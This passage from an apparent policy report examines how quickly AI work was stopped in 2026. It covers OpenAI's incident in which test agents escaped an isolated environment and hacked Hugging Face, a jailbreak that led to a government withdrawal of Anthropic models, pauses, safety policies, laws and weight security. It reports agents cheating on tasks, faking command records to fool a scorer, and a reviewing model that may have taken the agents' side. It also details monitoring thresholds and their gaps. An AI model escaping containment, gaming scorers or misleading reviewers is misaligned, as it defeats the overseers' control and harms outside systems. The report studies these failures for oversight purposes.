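| On-call staff traced the alert (27 June) | 50 days | 22 days | 6 days |
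| Responders received the final alert (19 July) | 72 days | Under 1 day | 6 days |

The time counted as "deciding" includes time when the people who knew were not telling the people who could act. The six days counted as carrying out the decision probably include some deciding too, since staff were still learning which models were involved. Verification took at least four more days, until staff found the missed checkpoint.

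By any of these counts, carrying out the stop took six of the 78 days. An instant off switch would have saved at most those six days, all of which came after the break-in. A decision on 27 June to stop would have saved more than three weeks and might have prevented the break-in.

If abilities double every four months, they grow by more than half in 78 days. A company that takes that long to respond could be dealing with a noticeably stronger model by the time it acts.

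### How clear the signs were at the time

Some of these signs look clearer now than they did then. Cheating on tasks is a familiar problem in AI training, and OpenAI had fixed most of the cases it found. One agent's failed attack in May could easily have looked like another case of cheating. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts were false alarms, so outsiders can't tell how often stopping for every such alert would have interrupted harmless work.

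From late June, it is harder to argue that the warning signs were clear only in hindsight. By 27 June, on-call staff knew about the message board and the route through the network. By 5 July, responders knew that the service had been under hostile control. Both findings were recognizably serious, even without knowing about Hugging Face. But different people held different parts of the evidence. Eight days after on-call staff had identified the board, the people leading the 5 July response still didn't understand that it existed or why it mattered.

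OpenAI judged the early signals slightly differently in two accounts published on the same day. It wrote in the technical report that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the blog post that they "should have".

The reasons for the 27 June decision are still unknown. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. Better training and clearer rules could help if the on-call staff mistook the activity for ordinary cheating, but if they saw the danger and felt unable to interrupt an important test, they needed more authority.

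Some evidence points to pressure to keep going. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduced part of a New York Times report about two employees who had warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the employees, the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The messages, which the newspaper had seen, predate the incident and don't explain the choice made on 27 June, but they suggest that faster alerts alone would not have been enough.

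The independent assessment can't settle this, because OpenAI's response was outside its scope. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July, so OpenAI is the only source for the dates in May, June and late July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the assessment, but the investigators wrote that they had noted every removal that was important to their conclusions.

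The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model had been responsible for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Jackson and Ford (2026) called the new details scary and the limits of the investigation terrifying in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*.

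### Safeguards that were switched off

OpenAI had run ExploitGym without the safeguards it uses for customers because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. After the incident, it tested those safeguards and found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. A separate review system would also have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The incident is therefore weak evidence that the versions customers use would behave as the models did in the incident.

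The incident is stronger evidence about testing. Measuring a model's full capabilities often means removing safeguards, so a company can end up running its strongest model under its weakest restrictions. OpenAI relied on an isolated environment to make up for the missing safeguards, but the agents got out of it. The company already used monitors to read models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations.

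### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Automated detectors pass suspicious activity to more thorough AI reviewers, and OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the monitoring's compute use at roughly 20% of that used for the inference it monitors.

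For the most severe alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause it unless they could show that nothing was wrong, and they had already traced the alert to real activity.

However, the rule might not have covered that alert. It applies to likely violations of a critical security boundary, and in August OpenAI was still working out which behaviour belongs at each severity level.

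On 19 July, a pause within 30 minutes would have come by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. But staff would have needed to know what to pause, and they linked the alert to ExploitGym only later. OpenAI is building tools to stop evaluations by model, task or type of work, and it plans to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the alert. It has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. The restart rule matters as much as how quickly a run is stopped, given what happened after 7 July.

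OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, which would have been ample time for a decision that should take half an hour. But this is the company's own estimate, made after the event. While investigating, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to catch this kind of behaviour, so they would probably do better on a repeat of this incident than on something new.

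The estimate also leaves out false alarms, which could decide whether the rule works. Suppose OpenAI launches 30,000 agents and the monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000. Staff would get three false alerts and could check them all in an hour and a half. If it wrongly flagged one in 100, they would get 300, which at 30 minutes each is 150 hours of work. They would soon have to choose between pausing most tests and ignoring most alerts. (These rates are invented.)

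The monitors also depend on accurate records. The agents wrote openly about cheating, so anyone reading could easily catch them. But Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had made it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. All were small, obvious experiments, apparently aimed at the automatic scorer rather than at people. OpenAI reported that no such attempt it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The investigators' finding is still a reason to keep a separate record that agents can't access.

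### How far one case can be generalised

One case can show that a well-resourced company failed to use warning signs that came weeks before the harm, but not how often this happens. People investigate incidents that end badly, so they learn little about alerts that staff handled well or dangerous behaviour that nobody noticed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. OpenAI is therefore not the only company whose containment has failed, though this doesn't show that the other two also missed warnings.

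The six days it took to stop the model are no guide to how long a wider halt would take, because they reflect a halt at a single company. Only a few staff used the model, so shutting it down cut off no customers. Even so, the company missed a checkpoint of the model. A halt across several companies would involve many more copies, and some companies might not want to find all of theirs.

Future agents may also be harder to catch. The July 2026 agents crashed a service and left tens of thousands of messages where staff could find them, and OpenAI still took 78 days to stop the model. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warned that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might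 be the last one people get.

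## Stoppages ordered by government or chosen by companies in 2026

A month before the Hugging Face break-in, the United States government made Anthropic withdraw two models it had released three days earlier. Anthropic cut off every customer within five hours of receiving the order. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) says the government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. In November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed some of its own research without being ordered to.

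### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

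| Friday 12 June, Eastern Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Morning | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success |
| 1:00 pm | By phone, officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 2:30 pm | The 90 minutes run out |
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the export-control directive |
| About 8:50 pm | Anthropic posts a notice of the suspension |
| About 10:00 pm | Both models are offline |

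The time of the notice is uncertain because the copy in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) is timestamped 12:50 am on 13 June with no time zone. If the site uses Coordinated Universal Time, that would be 8:50 pm Eastern on 12 June. Compliance therefore took at most about four hours and forty minutes, and perhaps an hour less.

The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown on Anthropic's* and the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) both say Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the directive itself. This is probably a mistake. An Anthropic source told Axios that the 90-minute demand came in the 1 pm call, more than four hours before the letter, and Herrera and Nolan also place it before the export controls. Anthropic later wrote that the order took effect immediately, which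 rules out a 90-minute allowance. More likely, the company let an informal deadline pass and stopped only when it had a legal order.

Officials decided about a day after Jassy's call. But the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable 5, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Anthropic had also told the government several times about the planned release, and a source close to the company said nobody objected. Part of the government had therefore been worried for longer than a day and could have raised its concerns before any customer had the model.

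Anthropic carried out the order quickly because it controlled access to the models. It could switch them off in its own products and ask the cloud companies that resold them to do the same. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud service told customers Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions. Nobody had to search for forgotten copies, whereas OpenAI's staff did in July.

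### An order about foreigners that cut off everyone

The letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and warned of criminal and civil penalties. US export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"), so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter did not order a general shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for all of them. If it had already been checking identities, the same letter might have caused a much narrower halt.

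The letter was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. Just Security, a law and policy publication, says the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The department can send one without first writing a rule for the whole industry, which helps explain the speed. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* traces the authority for this letter to a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging and foundational technologies.

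Lawyers disagreed about whether that authority was broad enough. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review asks whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends a prompt to its model and receives a reply. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds' legal basis for ban on Anthropic's most powerful models looks increasingly*, thought it did not, and that the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, with Herrera and Nolan, raised the further problem that courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

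Anthropic complied without waiting for a court to settle any of this. The case is therefore good evidence of how quickly a company can comply, but weak evidence of how quickly the government could stop a company that resisted.

### Whether the danger justified the order

The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, described the flaws as minor and already known. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process "grounded in technical facts". It believed that applying the directive's standard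 to all frontier developers would halt nearly all their new releases.

Anthropic's later tests supported its description of the flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the same exploit code. The tested models included Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model the order did not affect. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked only the kinds of questions that defenders ask.

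The government was worried about the model behind the safeguards. Anthropic itself had called models of this class too dangerous for general release, and an administration official told Axios that no other company's model passed the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, even a harmless demonstration matters if it shows that people can get past the filter. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said that fixing the problem or pausing access would have avoided the order. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source on the government's side said Anthropic had at first refused to do anything, but a source close to the company denied this. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) adds that officials were reportedly worried about unauthorised Chinese access.

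The dispute is over how much one jailbreak reveals about others. Anthropic had set Fable 5's filters to block many harmless requests, so that a person who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. It judged that the Amazon technique fell within this margin. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities, despite thousands of hours of testing before release. On the published evidence, the technique did not justify withdrawing the model from everyone. But that evidence comes mostly from Anthropic, because the government never published its technical case.

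### Nineteen days to bring the models back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks were at an impasse. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, in a letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

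During that time, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so officials could test both before a broad release. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly and to give the government computing power for its own tests.

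Much of the remaining work was on a standard that nobody had when the order went out. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic began drafting a way to score jailbreaks on four points:

- how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

Based on Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first of these. An agreed scale might have let officials and the company decide within hours whether this jailbreak called for a new filter or a full withdrawal, but it would not have established who had the final say. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) quoted Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research firm FAR.AI, calling the government's approach "very ad hoc".

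The government's influence extended beyond the order. An official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, and a person familiar with the matter called this a de facto licensing regime. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages after officials raised concerns. A staged release is much less disruptive than a recall, because most customers have not yet built anything on the model. But it does not limit the developer's own use, and GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models that attacked Hugging Face from inside an OpenAI test.

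### Anthropic's postponed training run

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend) and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the delay, and he said he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January.

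Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from work on capabilities to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, in addition to dozens who moved in earlier months. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) lists two other restrictions. Anthropic held back general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, and it limited internal use of one frontier model until it had done more tests.

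Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Even if it recovers none, the six-week delay is modest. Fable 5.2 came out about five months ahead of the Epoch Capabilities Index trend, and six weeks is less than a third of that lead.

Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), published a day earlier by the critic CA23, argued that Anthropic would probably end up with less than a month of lead to use for safety. If that is right, the six-week delay would use up the whole lead. Investors did not seem alarmed. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

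Other critics doubted that the company was giving up much. A LessWrong commenter, Archimedes, asked under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pre-training and would have switched its chips to post-training anyway. Another commenter answered that someone inside the company would expose such a public deception, and a third pointed out that moving researchers away from capabilities is itself a sacrifice. The staff moves make a purely cosmetic pause less likely, but they don't show how the chips are being used. Anthropic has begun to embed outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and they could in principle check.

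Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the wider strategy, in which Amodei hopes that a leading company with high safety standards will get its rivals to raise theirs. Mowshowitz thinks those standards are still badly inadequate, and that Anthropic pushes its rivals to go faster by racing to stay in front.

### The 14-day wait

Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. He described this as an experiment, and the wait may get longer. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, wrote that the announcement came weeks after Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. That is hard to reconcile with the company's verdict that Mythos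 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. The wait applies to every model that advances the frontier, whether or not it crosses the threshold, so staff don't have to agree that a test result is alarming before they hold the model back.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was scathing about how short the 14-day wait was. He supposed that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer control it. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. He also criticised Amodei for proposing a legal wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone while refusing to adopt one alone.

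Häggström made clear that his figure of 84 days is generous to Anthropic, because it assumes that research stops completely during each wait. Researchers can keep using the previous model. As an invented example, if the old model makes research 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one 1.9 times, researchers would do in 14 days with the old model what would take them about 12.5 days with the new one. Each wait would then delay progress by about a day and a half, and six waits by about nine days. If the new model instead made research twice as fast as the old one did, each wait would delay progress by seven days.

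The wait may be more useful as time for testing. It is much longer than the 24-hour review before Mythos Preview's first internal use, and long enough for many automated tests and some work by outside evaluators, though not for a human trial in a laboratory. It would help only if Anthropic withheld the model when the results were worrying or the tests were still unfinished on day 14.

### Stopping a product and stopping development

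| What stopped | Who decided | How fast | For how long | What kept running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The Commerce Department; Anthropic extended it to all users | Under five hours from the letter | 14 days for some Mythos 5 users, 19 for Fable 5 | Training, older Claude models, rivals' models and open-weight models; the order did not bar American staff from internal use |
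| Immediate general release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, after officials raised concerns | Before general release, so there was little to withdraw | Until the wider release | Access for the first users, older models, rivals' models and open-weight models; staging does not limit internal use or training |
| Pre-training of Anthropic's next frontier model | Anthropic | Before the run began | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research, most internal use, current Claude models, rivals and open-weight models |
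| Use of a new Anthropic model to improve the next | Anthropic | Automatic once training ends | 14 days for each model | The same research with older models, other uses of the new model, rivals and open-weight models |

The June order shows that a government can cut off hundreds of millions of people's access to a hosted model in an evening if the developer obeys. This required no new technology or agreement from other companies. For a hosted product like this, as for OpenAI's research model, noticing the problem and deciding what to do are likely to take longer than the shutdown.

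The order slowed development only by accident. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who speculated that people worried about extinction from AI might welcome the order because it slowed development. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to its newest models for 18 days, longer than the wait the company later chose for itself. But they still had Opus 4.8, their American colleagues could use the new models, and the order did not prevent Anthropic from training a successor.

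Neither the government nor Anthropic interrupted a large training run in these cases. Anthropic postponed one that had not begun, which is easier because it leaves no half-trained model or reserved chips idle. Every company involved eventually cooperated, and none had to trust that a rival was stopping too. The models' weights stayed on machines that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled, so the letter covered every copy.

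A halt to training would also be much harder to check. In June, any customer could find out whether Fable 5 was off by trying to use it, but people outside Anthropic have no such test for whether the company has started its postponed run or whether its researchers are keeping to the 14 days.

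## Safety rules and protections prepared in advance

A written rule can specify in advance what should trigger a stop or a stronger safeguard, though it can't reveal a hidden training run. Anthropic published the first such policy for frontier models, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023, when language models were essentially chat programs. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had wanted a way to deal with risks that did not yet exist but could emerge quickly.

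### If-then commitments

The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a stated level of ability, such as helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to apply a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Under ASL-2, the baseline, the company trained models to refuse dangerous requests and guarded the weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 safeguards had to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

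Anthropic wrote in its original policy, in a passage quoted by PC Gamer, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards weren't ready. Such a rule reduces the time needed to decide on a response, and building the safeguards early reduces the time needed to carry it out.

The first policy also included a safety margin. Anthropic wanted its tests to give a warning while a model was still at least six times below the threshold in effective compute. If effective compute doubled every four months (an invented rate), growing through that margin would take about ten months. Testing every three months would then leave at least seven months between the warning and the threshold, and testing every six months would leave at least four.

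According to its public record of revisions (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic extended the testing interval from three months to six in October 2024 so that teams would not rush their tests. It also dropped the sixfold margin because nobody could yet estimate one with confidence. The company admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques and that one round had finished three days late. These lapses were small, but they came in the policy's first year, when the models were still well short of the thresholds.

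Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made similar promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to name the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds and faced no penalty for breaking its promise. In March 2026, Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), counted 11 companies besides Anthropic with such a framework, fewer than had signed in Seoul.

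### A plan for pausing together

An if-then policy stops only the company that wrote it. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed a way for one company's test result to stop the others too. They say a model "fails" a test when the test finds a dangerous ability. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and similar ones.
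3. Other developers learn of the result and pause work on similar models of their own.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

The pause would cover training, fine-tuning, release and the publication of related research. Developers would also restrict access to similar models that customers already use, which they can't do if they have published the weights. Alaga and Schuett were less sure whether the related research itself should stop. They suggested a stricter threshold for resuming than for pausing, so a model would have to pass harder and more varied tests before work on it restarted.

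They described four ways to run the scheme: public pressure alone, a contract between developers, a single auditor that tests everyone's models, or a legal requirement. They thought the single auditor was especially promising because it would apply the same tests to every company, be less biased than a company testing itself, and be able to notify the others directly. A contract is weaker because a developer could ignore it and pay the penalty. Any version in which rivals agree to hold back might break antitrust law, though separate agreements with an auditor or industry body might avoid this.

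Alaga and Schuett did not say how dangerous a result must be to trigger a pause, or how alike two models must be for both to stop. These are the plan's most contentious judgements, and companies would have strong reasons to argue about them when a decision was urgent. If developers used different auditors, a developer that had fallen behind might even want to trigger a pause so that it could catch up.

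In the summer of 2026, two companies separately paused training after a warning. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks, and that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. No shared scheme required any rival to stop with them, and none set the conditions for restarting.

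### The first threshold, in May 2025

Claude Opus 4 was the first serious test of Anthropic's if-then rule. The company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how it began preparing stronger safeguards while its then-latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need them. Anthropic had publicly outlined its plans in October 2024. The safeguards included classifiers that check requests and replies for dangerous content, tighter limits on access to the model weights, and a procedure for responding quickly to new jailbreaks.

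When Opus 4 was ready in May 2025, Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3. Its policy required stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if the company could not yet show that the model was far enough below one, so Anthropic had to apply ASL-3. It could do so because the safeguards already existed, about 20 months after the first policy and seven months after the published outline. If staff had started work only when the test results came in, Anthropic would have had to hold the model back for months or release it without the protection.

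Anthropic relaxed one part of the standard on 14 May, eight days before it released Opus 4, by amending a footnote so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that the relevant danger was large numbers of people getting past the filters, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by an employee. That argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but the timing is awkward and shows that a company can change its own rule just before the rule applies.

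### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the commitment to pause whenever its safeguards fell short. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections but turned stronger measures for more capable models into recommendations for the whole industry, saying it could not promise to follow them alone.

Anthropic gave three main reasons for changing its policy. First, the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had moved slowly and were prioritizing economic growth and competition. Third, some of the safeguards for later models might be impossible for one company to build. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave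 Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a halt.

Competition was the underlying problem. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Semafor reported an executive as saying that it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

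The new policy still has conditions under which the company would delay. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as AI or weapons development.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead |
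| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To delay until its own protections are as good |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A competitor is close and has weak protections | No promise to delay |

The last row, an inference from the other three, describes the situation Anthropic considers likely enough to plan for. Frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the promise in the first row may seldom apply and would lapse once a rival caught up.

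### Did the company break its word?

According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its promise to pause. Some of them concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. But the promise was weaker than many people had believed. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this exception to cover any developer that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that this made all the commitments conditional in principle, but they fault Anthropic for not correcting the impression that the pause was binding.

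They disliked the change at first but came to accept most of it. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the honest explanation to a promise that nobody would keep. They also welcome the new risk reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months and which cover some models that only its staff can use. But they still see a loss, because a company that stops work shows that it takes a danger seriously, and a report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending the release would not have the same effect on governments or rivals.

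On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signers wrote that the company "has quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They included the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and Nate Soares of MIRI, but also Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of faster AI development. People with such different aims are unlikely to agree on a remedy, so the statement is mainly evidence of how widely people distrust the company's reputation for safety.

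It is hard to defend the claim that Anthropic made the February change quietly, since the company explained it in a public post and listed it in a changelog. It is fair to say that the change weakened Anthropic's promises about future models, but the company kept the protections already in place.

Events later in 2026 complicate this argument by showing that a company can still stop after dropping its promise to do so. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, and in November it delayed its next pre-training run although no rule required it to. But its managers could have decided not to delay, and outsiders had no written trigger to hold them to. Amodei wrote in his November essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, which leaves the test entirely to the company. He also wants a law that would block the training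 or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety, as Barbara Ortutay of the Associated Press reported. Such a law would bring back the old if-then rule and apply it to all developers.

### How long laws have taken

Laws would reduce the problem of competition, but they take longer to write than company policies. The table shows the time from the first formal proposal to the date each set of rules applies.

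| Law | Proposed | Applies from | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, bans on certain uses | 21 April 2021 | 2 February 2025 | 45 months |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | 21 April 2021 | 2 August 2025 | 51 months |
| EU AI Act, power to fine developers of those models | 21 April 2021 | 2 August 2026 | 63 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring, original date | 21 April 2021 | 2 August 2026 | 63 months |
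| The same high-risk rules, latest date in a 2025 proposal | 21 April 2021 | 2 December 2027 | 79 months |
| California's SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 12 months |

The European Commission's original proposal had no specific duties for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, partly because of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The duties took effect 32 months after that release. The act left much of the detail to a code of practice, which was due by 2 May 2025, but the drafters did not finish it until 10 July, about three weeks before the duties applied. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, largely because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready.

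If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, as METR first estimated, it grows about 160-fold in 51 months. Legislators who wrote precise capability thresholds into a bill at the start of that period would probably be regulating the wrong models by the end.

California's SB 53 was much quicker. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. Senator Scott Wiener added most of the publishing and reporting duties in July 2025, less than six months before they took effect. But the work had begun with an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Wiener introduced in February 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. Counting from the introduction of SB 1047, California took almost 23 months.

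SB 53 also passed quickly because it was less strict than SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. SB 53 has no such requirement and lets companies choose their own thresholds. Most of the largest developers had already written a framework voluntarily, so the law made an existing practice mandatory. Williams and Freund credit company frameworks with laying the foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. This suggests that voluntary policies can help laws pass sooner, even when companies later weaken those policies. However, legislators may also copy the policies' weaknesses.

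### Keeping the weights from thieves

Protecting model weights is harder to speed up. If someone steals the weights, the developer can't recall them, so the defences have to be in place before the model is worth stealing. A halt also depends on these defences, because a government order for a company to switch off its model doesn't affect a stolen copy on someone else's machines.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, grades defences from SL1 to SL5 by the attackers they could withstand. SL4 should stop ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers, and SL5 should stop those states' top-priority operations. RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic cited this passage when it rewrote its policy.

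With determination, a company could take some of the easier measures within a few months, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights, letting fewer people reach them and requiring two people to approve access. The outline Anthropic published in October 2024 also included slower measures, such as allowing only approved software on staff computers and checking where the company's hardware comes from. For the highest security levels, RAND proposed isolated networks and new hardware that could run a model without exposing its weights. Engineers would have to design and test that hardware, then install it in data centres that companies are already building. Replacing equipment in a finished data centre would cost far more than specifying the right hardware at the start.

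Anthropic's revised policy recommends roughly SL4 security for models that help expert teams create new biological weapons or that greatly accelerate AI research. Williams and Freund note that this is now a recommendation for the industry, and that Anthropic itself promises only to keep ASL-3 security and pursue research projects aimed at something better. The company's six-week training delay is long enough to remove unnecessary access or finish work already under way. It is too short to develop a standard of protection that nobody had two years earlier, and Anthropic has not claimed otherwise.

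### A head start for defenders

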